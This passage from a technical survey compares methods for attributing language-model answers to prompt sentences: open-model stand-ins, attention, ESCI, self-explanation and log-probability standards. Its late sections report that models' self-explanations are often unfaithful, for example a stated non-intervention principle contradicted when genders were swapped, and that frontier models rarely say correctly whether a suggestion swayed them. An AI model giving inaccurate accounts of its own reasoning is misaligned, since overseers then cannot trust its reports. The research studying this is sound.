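Noise in each model's scores limits how closely two models can agree. Chlenski and colleagues ran every model five more times. The open models reproduced their scores exactly, while the correlation between runs was 0.953 for GPT-4o and 0.958 for GPT-4.1. If the noise in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1's scores is independent, r² between them can't exceed the product of these correlations, 0.913, which is the lowest ceiling for any pair. Correcting each pair for its own ceiling raises the median r² only from 0.451 to 0.455, so noise explains almost none of the disagreement.

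Changes to the hosted models matter more. The new runs were about two months after the original ones, and GPT-4o's scores from the two dates had a correlation of 0.891 (r² = 0.79), slightly lower than the agreement between the two Llama 70B models. Gemini gave identical results in all five new runs, but their correlation with the original run was only 0.925. A comparison with a hosted model can therefore go out of date even if the model's name stays the same.

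Missing log-probabilities add another uncertainty. When a hosted model assigns nearly all its probability to "true", every variant of "false" can drop out of the top 19 tokens, and the log-odds cannot be calculated. The BoolQ comparison used only deletions with complete values for both models, which excluded the cases where the hosted model was most confident. This kept 95% of the deletions for the median open-to-closed pair but only 75% for pairs that included GPT-4.1.

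The researchers also tried filling the gaps with extreme values, which lowered the open-to-closed median for attributions from 0.404 to 0.165. This drop is weak evidence about the models because, for GPT-4.1, the invented values made up 15% of the data but 81% of its variance. The published results for ANLI and RACE do rely on filled-in values, and on ANLI between 13.5% and 51% of a hosted model's label scores were missing. The size of those coefficients is therefore less certain than the size of the BoolQ ones, although attributions still agreed less than predictions when the researchers varied the filled-in value.

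### Why the gap nearly disappears within one label

Agreement on predictions looks high partly because most models usually answer correctly. Suppose two models give log-odds that average about 4 when the correct answer is "true" and about −4 when it is "false". Each model's values vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 2, independently of the other's, so one model's confidence on a question doesn't help predict the other's. If half the correct answers are "true", r² between their log-odds over all the questions is still 0.64, because both models are usually right.

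Attributions don't get this boost because each one is a difference between two log-odds for the same question, so a constant shift toward the correct answer cancels out. Chlenski and colleagues recalculated the BoolQ results for subsets of the questions to see how much the boost matters.

| Questions | Predictions, median r² | Attributions, median r² | Pairs with higher agreement on predictions |
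|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 | 55 of 55 |
| Correct answer "true" | 0.498 | 0.428 | 52 of 55 |
| Correct answer "false" | 0.407 | 0.429 | 19 of 55 |
| Both models correct | 0.883 | 0.586 | 55 of 55 |
| Both correct, answer "true" | 0.214 | 0.559 | 3 of 55 |
| Both correct, answer "false" | 0.197 | 0.508 | 2 of 55 |

Among inputs with the same label, the two models agree only slightly more on their predictions than on which sentences mattered. Among those that both models also get right, they agree far more on which sentences mattered than on how confident to be.

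The reversal warrants some caution because keeping only correct answers with one label removes all log-odds on the wrong side of zero, and narrowing a variable's range usually lowers its correlations. The selection doesn't restrict the attributions in the same way. Chlenski and colleagues present the result as a diagnostic to accompany the pooled figures, not replace them.

The table does undermine the simple contrast between agreeing on answers and disagreeing on reasons. The study's abstract for ICML, a machine-learning conference, states that agreement on predictions "substantially overstates" agreement on behaviour, but it does not mention the labels. The models still disagree about which inputs mattered, since the median for attributions is between 0.43 and 0.59 in every subset, well below the ceiling.

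Agreement on predictions also remains useful for choosing a stand-in, since its rank correlation with agreement on attributions was 0.94 across the 55 pairs. Some of that correlation probably comes from Qwen 0.5B, which is in ten of the pairs and does badly on both measures. In the experiment on agents by Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, better imitation didn't lead to better attribution, but they compared attributions with annotated sources, not with another model's attributions.

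### Changing the instructions instead of deleting text

Besides deleting sentences, Chlenski and colleagues replaced the instructions for 400 ANLI questions with ten alternatives that an automated prompt optimizer had written for GPT-4.1. They then compared how much each model's log-odds shifted.

The new instructions made the models' predictions more alike, raising the mean r² from 0.385 to 0.480, but the shifts had a mean r² of only 0.092. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 reached 0.840 for predictions and 0.095 for shifts. The predictions cover all labels, so they have the same advantage as in the pooled BoolQ results. Still, knowing how one model reacts to new instructions helps little in predicting how another will react, even when both come from the same company.

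### The size and direction of a change

For the five open models, Chlenski and colleagues could look at why attributions differ. Just before choosing a token, a model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers, a vector z. The log-odds between two tokens are the dot product of z with a fixed vector v, the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. If deleting a sentence changes z by Δz, its attribution is

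Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ · ‖v‖ · cos(Δz, v)

The first factor is the size of the change, the second is constant for a given model and task, and the third is the direction of the change relative to v. A large change at right angles to v does not change the log-odds, while a small change along v can reverse the answer.

On BoolQ, the median r² between open models was 0.843 for the size of a deletion's effect and 0.201 for its direction. The models seem to agree much more on how far a deletion shifts z than on which answer it favours. But most of the agreement on size comes from the structure of the prompt. Removing an instruction changes z a great deal in every model, and shuffling sizes among segments with the same role and position still gives 0.681. For passage sentences alone, agreement is 0.599 on size and 0.137 on direction.

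Despite the low agreement on direction, agreement on attributions reached 0.394 for the same passage sentences and models. A likely reason is that the comparison of directions gives every sentence equal weight, including those that hardly change z. An attribution multiplies the direction by the size of the effect, so sentences with large effects count most.

The agreement also appears mainly in the later layers. When the researchers applied the output step to the models' intermediate layers, r² between attributions stayed below about 0.08 for the first half of the layers and rose to about 0.40 at the last layer. Replacing v with random directions gave an r² of only 0.11 at the last layer, so most of the final agreement is specific to the choice between "true" and "false".

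### Attention is similar across models but a poor guide

Attention weights are a popular shortcut for explaining models because they need only one run and no deletions. Chlenski and colleagues combined the weights of all the attention heads in three ways: averaging, taking the maximum, and "rollout", which traces attention through successive layers. They then tested how well one open model's attention matched another's and how well it predicted other models' attributions.

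| Signal in the open model | r² with the same signal in another open model | r² with another model's attributions | r² with their size, ignoring sign | The same, passage sentences only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attention | 0.904 | 0.002 | 0.199 | 0.136 |
| Maximum attention | 0.859 | 0.002 | 0.118 | 0.121 |
| Attention rollout | 0.861 | 0.003 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| Size of the change in z | 0.843 | – | 0.108 | 0.425 |

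Chlenski and colleagues call this pattern an "access-validity inversion" because the signals that require access to a model's internals agree most across models but are least informative about the effects of deletions. Even Qwen 0.5B attends to the same sentences as larger Qwen models, although its attributions are very different from theirs.

The near-zero values in the third column are partly unavoidable, because attention is never negative and so can't show whether a sentence made "true" more or less likely. In a fairer test that ignores the sign, mean attention explains 20% of the variation, or 14% for passage sentences. The size of the change in z, another internal signal, explains 42.5% for passage sentences, so the inversion doesn't apply equally to all internal signals.

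In *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) found similar stability in a much larger group. For each of 67 open models, they averaged the attention each token received, then compared the results across models on 850 documents. Each model's rank correlation with the consensus of the others averaged 0.87. For 16 of the models, they also used gradients to estimate how strongly each token influenced the model's predictions. These estimates agreed somewhat less across models (0.77) than attention did (0.86).

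Within one model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B, attention had a rank correlation of 0.635 with gradient-based influence. That is a much closer relationship than Chlenski and colleagues found, but the gradient-based measure has no sign, covers every prediction the model makes throughout the document, and describes tiny changes to a token instead of the removal of a whole sentence. Attention may track how much a model reacts to a piece of text overall without showing how that text affected one particular answer.

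Maiorca and colleagues also prove that if two models respond smoothly to their inputs and give nearly the same next-token probabilities, their sensitivities to small input changes must be similar. This doesn't conflict with the BoolQ results, because models that share only the most likely answer can still have quite different probabilities, and deleting a sentence isn't a small change.

Attention weights can give better results when they are combined more carefully. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* treats each attention head's weights as a separate feature and learns how to combine them to predict the effects of deletions. The resulting attributions are about as good as those of methods that need much more computation. Simple pooling seems to discard much of the information in these weights. But the method learns from deletions in the model it explains, so its success doesn't show that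 a stand-in's attention can explain a closed model.

### When Qwen 2.5 14B can explain GPT-4o

A median r² can hide large differences between prompts, so Chlenski and colleagues looked for a way to predict when a stand-in's explanation would match the closed model's. They used Qwen 2.5 14B, the best open stand-in for GPT-4o in the study, and considered only the passage's sentences.

For each prompt, they calculated how strongly Qwen's answer depended on any one sentence:

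1. Delete each passage sentence in turn and measure the change in Qwen's log-odds.
2. Give the change a positive sign if the sentence had supported Qwen's answer and a negative sign if it had counted against it.
3. Take the largest value as the prompt's "support".

This calculation uses nothing from GPT-4o. The researchers ranked the prompts by support and checked whether the same sentence was most influential for both models, meaning that deleting it changed the log-odds the most in either direction.

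On the one-third of prompts with the strongest support, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 47% on the rest and about 59% overall. For the top third, choosing a sentence at random would succeed 29% of the time. Choosing the sentence that shares the most content words with the question would succeed 63% of the time, so much of Qwen's success there can be matched without a language model. The scores themselves also agreed much more closely in the top third, with an r² of 0.57, compared with 0.14 in the rest.

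The pattern held for all six hosted models. Qwen matched their most influential sentence 76% to 86% of the time in the top third of prompts and 43% to 53% in the rest. Llama 3.1 8B did so 70% to 84% and 42% to 48% of the time. Pairs of hosted models agreed at similar rates, 78% and 49%, when the researchers split the prompts by Qwen's support. So on prompts where one sentence is decisive, a 14-billion-parameter open model identifies GPT-4o's most influential sentence about as well as another commercial model would.

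Qwen's confidence is much less useful than support for predicting when it will agree with the hosted models on which sentence mattered most. In the third of prompts where Qwen's log-odds were strongest, its top sentence matched theirs 57% of the time, compared with 61% in the rest. A model can be confident without depending on any one sentence, either because of what it learned in training or because several sentences point to the same answer.

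The method works mainly for answers that a passage states outright. The stand-in answered "true" in more than 80% of the top-third prompts. For Qwen's "true" answers, the match with hosted models was 80% to 90% on prompts with strong support and 40% to 56% on the others. For its "false" answers, the match was 53% to 68% on prompts with strong support and 44% to 52% on the others. A "false" answer often depends on something the passage doesn't mention, which deleting sentences can't reveal.

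Qwen was also a poor guide to errors it didn't share. When a hosted model answered wrongly and Qwen made the same mistake, they had the same top sentence on 66% to 80% of prompts in the top third. When Qwen answered correctly, they matched on only 40% to 49%, no better than on prompts with weak support. Comparing the two models' answers would identify these cases but wouldn't explain the errors.

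### Why other studies report closer matches

Liu, Kandpal and Raffel found a correlation of 0.94 between Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, which is equivalent to an r² of 0.88. Chlenski and colleagues tested the same two models on BoolQ. For passage sentences, they found an r² of 0.57 in the third of prompts where the 8B model's answer had the strongest support and 0.16 in the rest. Both studies used the same models, so the difference must come from the task and the measurement.

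Several features of HotpotQA make agreement more likely. Its long prompts include many irrelevant paragraphs that both models can ignore. The answer is usually a name or phrase from the text, and almost any model will give it a lower probability when the sentence containing it is removed. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel also had the small model score the large model's answer, while Chlenski and colleagues measured the balance between two fixed labels. The strong-support prompts in BoolQ are the closest equivalent to a HotpotQA question. The rise from 0.16 to 0.57 suggests that having one decisive sentence explains much of the difference, but not all of it.

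The fidelity of over 90% that Liu, Yu and colleagues report is harder to compare, because it measures faithfulness, and an explanation can be faithful in their sense even if its scores are wrong. Suppose two models both start with log-odds of 5 in favour of "yes", and the effects of three sentences simply add up. The closed model's attributions are 3, 1 and 0, and the stand-in's are 1, 3 and 0. Removing all three sentences leaves both models with log-odds of 1, still in favour of "yes". The stand-in's explanation therefore predicts every answer correctly, for a fidelity of 100%, although it ranks the wrong sentence as most important and r² between the two sets of scores is only 0.02.

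In the 2025 version of the sentiment results, explanations can predict a model's answers accurately without being good attributions. Explanations from Qwen 2.5 0.5B predicted 98.8% of its own answers but only 26.4% of GPT-4o's and 12.7% of GPT-4o mini's, which suggests that Qwen 2.5 0.5B gives almost every sentence the same label. Since there are only two labels, reversing all of these predictions would give 73.6% accuracy for GPT-4o and 87.3% for GPT-4o mini. Explanations from Qwen 2.5 7B predicted just under 90% of GPT-4o's answers, clearly better than the reversed predictions, but 86.9% of GPT-4o mini's, which is slightly worse.

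Liu, Yu and colleagues select prompts with matching answers, but this explains less of the contrast. The nearest equivalent in the BoolQ results is the subset that both models answer correctly, where the median r² for attributions rises from 0.451 to 0.586. The choice of task probably matters too, because a film review's sentiment often depends on a few plainly positive or negative words, which most models recognize.

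Nobody appears to have calculated both measures on the same prompts, so the exact contribution of each difference is unknown. Liu, Yu and colleagues released the outputs of all twelve models for every altered prompt, and others could use these to refit the explanations and compare their scores directly.

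## Training a separate scorer and asking the model itself

Rezaee and colleagues train a small network on the closed model's prompts and answers instead of using an open model. Their method, ESCI, can then explain new answers without querying the closed model again. An even simpler option is to ask the closed model which parts of the prompt mattered.

### How ESCI works

ESCI attributes one chosen sentence of an answer to the sentences of the prompt. The training has four steps:

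1. Collect 20,000 prompts with the target model's answers, split them into sentences and turn each sentence into an embedding.
2. Train a scorer to tell true pairs of prompt and answer from false ones. It gives each pair an energy, a number that should be low when the two belong together.
3. Train a second network, the interpreter, to pick prompt sentences. It learns to make the energy low for the picked sentences with the chosen answer sentence, and high for the remaining sentences with it. A penalty discourages it from picking many.
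4. From time to time during step 3, send the target model a prompt containing only the picked sentences, and update the scorer with the new answer. Rezaee and colleagues consider this optional for standard benchmarks.

The scorer sees two kinds of false pairs. Some replace the model's answer with one from a human or another model, which teaches the scorer the target's style. Others hide part of each prompt and answer, then combine what is left of one prompt with what is left of another prompt's answer. These mismatched fragments get 90% of the weight in training. For a true pair (x, y), the loss is

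L = −log [ h(x, y) / ( h(x, y) + Σ h(x′, y′) ) ], with h(x, y) = exp(−E(x, y)/τ)

where E is the energy, the sum runs over the false pairs, and τ is a constant, here 0.1. The fraction is a softmax, so the scorer learns to pick the true pair out of a line-up.

When the false answers come from other prompts, a perfect scorer's energy falls exactly as log P(y | x) − log P(y) rises. This P(y | x) differs from the probability in S(x) because the target model always received the whole prompt in step 2, while the scorer receives only part of it. The scorer therefore learns how well the visible sentences predict an answer written with the full prompt, not what the model would write without the hidden sentences. A sentence that usually accompanies an answer can get credit for it without having caused it. Only step 4 gives the scorer information about how the model responds to shortened prompts.

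Rezaee and colleagues tested whether the scorer can distinguish a sentence's real source from another sentence on the same topic. The scorer gave the real source the lower energy in 95.4% of 500 cases, compared with 57.2% for a version trained only on style. Another language model wrote these cases, and a sentence counted as the real source if it logically supported the answer. The test therefore measures corroborative attribution, not whether the source influenced the model.

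### When the training cost pays off

Rezaee and colleagues calculate that ESCI's 20,000 training queries are offset after 20 prompts, because their version of LIME uses up to 1,000 altered prompts for each explanation. ESCI's advantage is smaller against methods that need fewer queries. For a 15-sentence prompt, C-LIME with ten altered prompts per sentence needs about 150 queries, so ESCI's training is offset after about 130 prompts. Leave-one-out with one new answer per prompt needs 16 queries, which raises the number to 1,250 prompts.

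The figure of 20,000 equals the size of the training set, so it seems to leave out the queries in step 4. Training also takes about 30 hours on two graphics cards, and a user has to repeat it for each target model and type of task.

### Faithfulness on WikiBio

The main test uses WikiBio, a dataset of short biographies with tables of facts. Rezaee and colleagues turned each table into sentences such as "The debutyear is 1993." and told the model to write a biography using only these facts. Each method then picked the prompt sentences that led to one sentence of the biography.

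To score a method, the researchers ran the model once with only the sentences the method picked and once with only the others. The score is how well the first output preserves the chosen biography sentence minus how well the second does. They measured this in three ways: whether the new text implies the original sentence (entailment), how similar their embeddings are, and the original sentence's log-likelihood under forced scoring. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

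| Method | Access to the target | Entailment | Embedding similarity | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Log-probability | 0.149 | – | – |
| LIME | Text only | 0.131 | 0.301 | 0.421 |
| Leave-one-out | Log-probability | 0.123 | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash picks the sentences | Text only | 0.120 | 0.033 | 0.145 |
| ESCI | Text only | 0.108 | 0.023 | 0.124 |
| Llama-3.1-8B picks the sentences itself | Text only | 0.066 | −0.099 | −0.147 |
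| String matching | Text only | 0.060 | 0.240 | 0.725 |
| Random choice | None | −0.244 | −0.107 | −0.180 |

One version of LIME measures the log-probability of the original sentence, and the text-only version measures the BERTScore between the new text and that sentence. In the entailment test, the text-only version scores 12% lower on faithfulness. This difference of 0.018 is small, and not much larger than the variation between random seeds (standard deviations of 0.011 and 0.007). Text-only LIME also scores higher than leave-one-out with log-probabilities.

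However, the entailment test compares texts, which probably favours the text-only version. The gap would probably be largest on the log-likelihood test, but Rezaee and colleagues did not run the log-probability methods through it because they consider that circular.

ESCI scores below text-only LIME in all three tests. It also scores slightly below Gemini 2.5 Flash, which rated the importance of each prompt sentence and needed no training on the target. ESCI's advantage is that, once trained, it makes no requests to any model.

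The scoring in every row is flawed because it rewards picking more sentences. An explanation that picked all of them would get a perfect 1 for log-likelihood. Each method keeps every sentence with a positive score, so the number picked can differ between methods. ESCI's penalty on picking many sentences may lower its results here, and the random method's negative scores may be partly due to how few sentences it picks.

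The results for a second target, Gemma-2-9B, add little independent support. In the entailment test, ESCI, text-only LIME, string matching and Gemini all score exactly 0.180 higher on Gemma than on Llama with only the picked sentences, and exactly 0.060 higher with only the others. In the log-likelihood test, text-only LIME and string matching have the same final scores on both models, 0.421 and 0.725. Separate measurements on two models would almost never match this closely, so small differences in these tables are weak evidence.

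### Why string matching wins on log-likelihood

String matching finds prompt sentences that share names, numbers or other content words with the biography sentence, allowing for small differences in spelling. The biography sentence keeps 92% of the log-likelihood it gains from the full prompt when the prompt contains only these sentences, and 20% when they are removed. The figures for ESCI are 66% and 53%.

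The task is a better explanation for this result than the circularity that worries Rezaee and colleagues, which can't apply because string matching uses no token probabilities. The model copies facts into a biography, so the source of a phrase such as "Oakland Athletics" is usually the prompt sentence that contains it. The measure adds to string matching's advantage, because the probability of an exact name or date depends heavily on whether it appears in the prompt. For copying tasks, string matching can be more faithful than a trained scorer. It would work less well when an answer paraphrases the prompt or combines several facts.

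String matching does worse than ESCI in the entailment test, but that test is crude. The classifier can judge that one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither, and the researchers discard the "neither" option. If the new biography just leaves out a fact, "neither" is the correct judgment, but the score has to come from the other two options. Removing the matched sentences therefore still leaves an entailment score of 0.542.

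Llama also makes mistakes when copying. In one sample biography, it changed a baseball player's birth year from 1969 to 1968 and his home runs from 99 to 379. A second biography with the correct facts would contradict the first, even if the method had picked the right sentences.

### Agreement between the methods

Rezaee and colleagues compare each version of LIME with string matching but do not measure agreement between the two versions. Text-only LIME's top sentence was among string matching's top choices in 94.4% of cases, and log-probability LIME's in only 16.8%. If both comparisons cover the same biographies, the two versions can have chosen the same top sentence in at most 22.4% of cases. This limit is the sum of the 16.8% where both sentences could be among string matching's top choices and the 5.6% where neither could be.

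If the results are taken at face value, replacing log-probabilities with text changed the top sentence most of the time but lowered the entailment score by only 12%. But the 16.8% is surprisingly low given that the sentences string matching finds have a large effect on log-likelihood, so the bound is uncertain.

Methods with access to the model's internals don't agree closely either. The next table compares several methods with log-probability leave-one-out. It shows how often one method's top sentence is among the other's top two. Each range covers both directions of the comparison.

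| Method | Agreement with leave-one-out |
|---|---|
| LIME with log-probabilities | 63–76% |
| GradientSHAP, which averages gradients | 41–49% |
| Attention in the last layer | 32–43% |
| ESCI | 26–58% |
| Input × gradient | 25–26% |
| Attention rollout | 12–13% |

A sentence chosen at random from 15 has a 13% chance of being in the top two, so attention rollout does no better than random selection. ESCI agrees with leave-one-out about as well as some methods that need full access to the model. Even LIME and leave-one-out, which both use log-probabilities, often rank different sentences first.

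### When a model ranks its own inputs

To test self-explanation, Monteiro Paes and colleagues gave a model its own summary and the original article, split into numbered parts, and asked it to rank the most important 30% of the parts. They compared the area under this ranking's perturbation curve with the area under MExGen's. The articles came from the news datasets XSUM and CNN/Daily Mail.

| Articles and model | Measure | C-LIME | Leave-one-out | Model's own ranking |
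|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSUM, Granite-3.3-8B | Log-probability | 18.9 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| XSUM, Granite-3.3-8B | BARTScore | 15.4 | 14.2 | 12.4 |
| XSUM, DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 12.7 | 12.3 | 10.5 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Granite-3.3-8B | Log-probability | 17.3 | 16.9 | 7.1 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, Granite-3.3-8B | BARTScore | 11.9 | 11.0 | 8.9 |
| CNN/Daily Mail, DeepSeek-V3 | BARTScore | 14.1 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

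Granite's own rankings reach 41% to 50% of C-LIME's area when measured by log-probability, but 75% to 81% when measured by BARTScore, so a text-only test makes self-explanation look much better. DeepSeek-V3 reaches 83% and 96%, and on CNN/Daily Mail it matches leave-one-out with a single request. Because DeepSeek's log-probabilities are not available, we cannot tell whether its rankings would also score lower on the stricter log-probability test.

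C-LIME has a built-in advantage because each of its rankings uses the same measure as the test. The comparison also has no random ranking as a baseline, so part of the models' own scores may come from removing any text at all.

Rezaee and colleagues found mixed results for self-explanation. Llama explained its own answers less faithfully than Gemini did in all three tests. Gemma's own choices had the highest entailment score of any text-only method (0.289, against 0.228 for ESCI), although Rezaee and colleagues write that ESCI does better than self-explanation. Gemma's choices scored poorly in the other two tests, with −0.065 for embedding similarity and 0.014 for log-likelihood.

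*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compared log-probability attributions for a model's answer with those for its written explanation of that answer. For two small Llama models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, the average rank correlation was 0.11 to 0.22 with LIME and 0.39 to 0.46 with a gradient method. The words that influenced the answer were often different from those that influenced the explanation. An explanation can still name the right cause even if its wording depends on other parts of the prompt. Some of the disagreement measured with LIME may also be noise from using only 500 altered prompts.

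### Do explanations help predict newer models?

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares kinds of explanation by how much they help predict a model's answers. For each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, GPT-5 mini predicted the model's answer to a second question about a passage, with and without an explanation of the model's answer to the first. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exact matches.

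| Explanation | Gain in exact matches |
|---|---|
| MExGen's top-ranked sentence | 9.9–16.9 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 2.8–4.5 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 18.4–24.0 |

Naming the top-ranked sentence improved predictions more than the explanation the model gave after answering, but less than the reasoning it gave before answering. Much of the reasoning's value was not specific to the model. Llama's reasoning added 24.0 points when predicting Llama and an average of 18.2 when predicting the other two models.

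Stronger models can also give useful explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) studied 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models made yes-or-no decisions about short profiles, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other models then predicted the decision for a similar profile, with and without the first model's explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

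(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The result was 11% to 37%, depending on the model. In 5% to 15% of cases, the explanation led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men and gave a principle of not intervening as its reason. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men with the four women in the other lane, the model chose to swerve.

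They also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was better by only 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points out of a total of 30 to 36, so most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could have supplied.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests don't suit self-explanations, partly because both answers and explanations can change from one run to the next. Mayne and colleagues estimated the effect of this randomness for two models. For Qwen3-32B, a perfect predictor would reach 77.8%, while the explanations achieved 35.6%, so randomness accounts for less than half of their shortfall from 100%.

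### Can a model tell whether a suggestion changed its answer?

Attribution requires a model to know whether a particular part of the prompt affected its answer. *Did the Model Use That?* (Zhou, Sang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on eleven frontier models. A user asks a factual question and suggests an answer, and the model has to end its reply by naming any information it relied on. The researchers then ask the question four more times without the suggestion. They count the suggestion as influential if the model adopted it but gave the same answer at most once in those four tries.

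This is a text-only form of leave-one-out for a single part of the prompt. Balanced accuracy is the average of how often the model credits an influential suggestion and how often it leaves out one that made no difference. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.50.

| Model | Credited the suggestion when it mattered | Credited it when it did not | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
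| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 68% | 10% | 0.79 |

GPT-5.5 had the best result of the eleven models. The newer GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Opus 5.5 did little better than guessing, so greater capability has not made models reliable on this question. These results are compatible with the more positive ones of Mayne and colleagues, because a model can describe its general criteria well enough to help with predictions and still fail to say whether one sentence changed its answer.

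Training helped a great deal. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned open models on the models' own replies, correcting only the final line to match the results of the reruns. But a model trained only on users' suggestions became worse at crediting other sources. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy for search results and other tool outputs fell from 0.72 to 0.53. Training on four kinds of information raised it to 0.84.

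Someone with text-only access can change the model's instructions but can't retrain it this way. On a smaller set of questions, Zhou and colleagues told two open models to name information only if the answer would have been different without it. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.51 for Qwen3-8B and fell from 0.80 to 0.72 for Qwen3-14B. For high-stakes uses, the researchers recommend checking such statements by rerunning the model without each piece of information.

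## Whether log-probability attributions are the right standard

Every gap reported so far is a distance between a proxy's attribution and the log-probability attribution. A gap is evidence against the proxy only if the log-probability attribution measures the right thing, and there are good arguments for and against this.

### The case for a fixed answer

Log-probability attributions keep the original answer and change only the prompt, so they don't require sampling new answers or judging whether two texts mean the same thing. They also detect drops in the model's confidence that leave the generated text unchanged. In the cross-tests by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, they were the only attributions that did well under all three measures.

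Shilpika and colleagues reach a score of this form from probability theory alone. A language model defines a probability distribution over texts, so the natural measure of what token i of prompt p contributes to response r is

Aᵢ = log [ P(r | p) / P(r | p with token i unknown) ]

The formula has no settings to tune and works for any architecture, but Shilpika and colleagues claim only that it describes the distribution over texts, not the model's decision process.

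Fixing the answer also gives a total that a method can divide up exactly. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) runs a model on the original prompt and on a copy in which the end-of-text token replaces every token under study, scoring the same stored response both times. It then carries the difference in log-probability back through the network, one operation at a time. For an operation with input a and output h, it uses the slope between the two runs, (h₁ − h₀)/(a₁ − a₀), rather than the slope at a single point, which ordinary gradients use. The token scores therefore add up to the measured difference. Tokens with positive scores supported the response, and those with negative scores opposed it.

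### Exact wording and abandoned answers

The main objection is that a model can usually express the same answer in many ways, and S(x) tracks only one of them. In the next invented example, a model can word the same recommendation in two ways, and the prompt contains a sentence about style and a sentence of evidence.

| Sentence removed | First wording | Second wording | Other answers | Drop for the first wording | Drop for the recommendation |
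|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | – | – |
| Style | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 1.79 | 0 |
| Evidence | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

If the original answer used the first wording, the log-probability attribution ranks the style sentence above the evidence. Yet removing the style sentence leaves the recommendation's total probability unchanged at 0.90.

A second objection is that forced scoring can measure the probability of an answer the model would no longer give. Without the sentence about Beyoncé's birth, the model in the earlier example answers "Not in the context", but forced scoring still feeds it "She was born and raised in" and measures the probability of "Houston". Suppose the removal lowers the probability of "She" from 0.90 to 0.05, and that of "Houston" after the forced words from 0.99 to 0.60. The log-probability then drops by 2.89 for "She" but only 0.50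 for "Houston". Most of the score comes from how the answer begins rather than the city it names, because the forced words have already ruled out a refusal.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* measures how much attribution a model's own earlier words can receive. When the generated words were eligible for scores, they received 29% of the total, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and formatting tokens the rest. The paper warns against concluding from such scores that the prompt hardly mattered, an error it calls the self-attribution fallacy. Its remedy is to hold the generated words fixed and score only the prompt, as the log-probability attribution does. This changed the ranking of the prompt tokens considerably, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the original and new rankings. The new scores measure only what the prompt adds once the earlier words of the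 answer are in place, so they don't capture the prompt's full effect.

### Logit, log-probability or probability

An attribution also depends on which number it explains. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* tests this on OLMoE-1B-7B, an open model that generated answers of up to 16 tokens to 120 questions from Natural Questions. The method was Integrated Gradients, which moves the input in a straight line from a baseline x₀, here all zeros, to the real token embeddings x, and adds up the gradients along the way:

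Aᵢ = (xᵢ − x₀ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is the position along the line and f is the number to explain. The experiment changed only f and compared the resulting rankings of the prompt tokens.

| Numbers compared | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 0.43 |

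The gradients of the three numbers for the same token t explain why the rankings differ:

∇ log P(t) = ∇zₜ − Σₛ P(s) ∇zₛ

∇P(t) = P(t) · ∇ log P(t)

The gradient of token t's logit is ∇zₜ. The gradient of its log-probability is ∇zₜ minus the average gradient of all the logits, weighted by their tokens' probabilities. An input that raises every logit equally therefore receives an attribution for the logit but none for the log-probability. When the model is almost certain of t, the average is almost equal to ∇zₜ, so the log-probability's gradient is close to zero.

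At any point, the gradients of probability and log-probability rank the inputs identically, because they differ only by the factor P(t), which is the same for every input. The attributions can still differ because they add up gradients along the line. The probability attribution gives the most weight to points where t is likely, while the log-probability attribution also counts points near the baseline, where the input carries almost no information and t may be very unlikely.

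Some of the disagreement may be numerical error. Integrated Gradients scores should add up to the change in f between the baseline and the real input. But OLMoE sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and when that choice switches along the line from the baseline to the real input, the output jumps in a way that gradients don't capture. Even with 200 steps along the line, the median mismatch was 47% of the change in f. Holding the choice of subnetworks constant reduced it to 17%. The rankings were still informative, since they beat random ones for 91% of the target tokens in a deletion test.

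The figures of 0.47 to 0.62 don't carry over directly to methods that remove text. With leave-one-out, probability and log-probability always give the same order. Shapley values can reverse it, because they average over many subsets. For three sentences, A's Shapley score minus B's is

½ [f(A) − f(B)] + ½ [f(A, C) − f(B, C)]

Suppose the answer's probability is 0.10 with only A present, 0.01 with only B, 0.60 with A and C, and 0.90 with B and C. Averaged over the cases with and without C, A's score minus B's is −0.105 in probability, which ranks B higher, but +0.95 in log-probability, which ranks A higher. The ranking changes because log-probability differences depend on ratios, and 0.10 is ten times 0.01. Log-probability attribution is therefore one of several defensible standards, and a proxy could match it poorly while matching another more closely.

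### Circular evaluation

An evaluation is circular when it judges a method by the quantity that the method itself uses. Leave-one-out with log-probabilities is the clearest case. If a test removes one sentence and measures the drop in log-probability, no other ranking can start with a sentence that scores higher, because leave-one-out has already measured that drop for every sentence. Its success on this test is therefore no reason to prefer log-probability over another measure.

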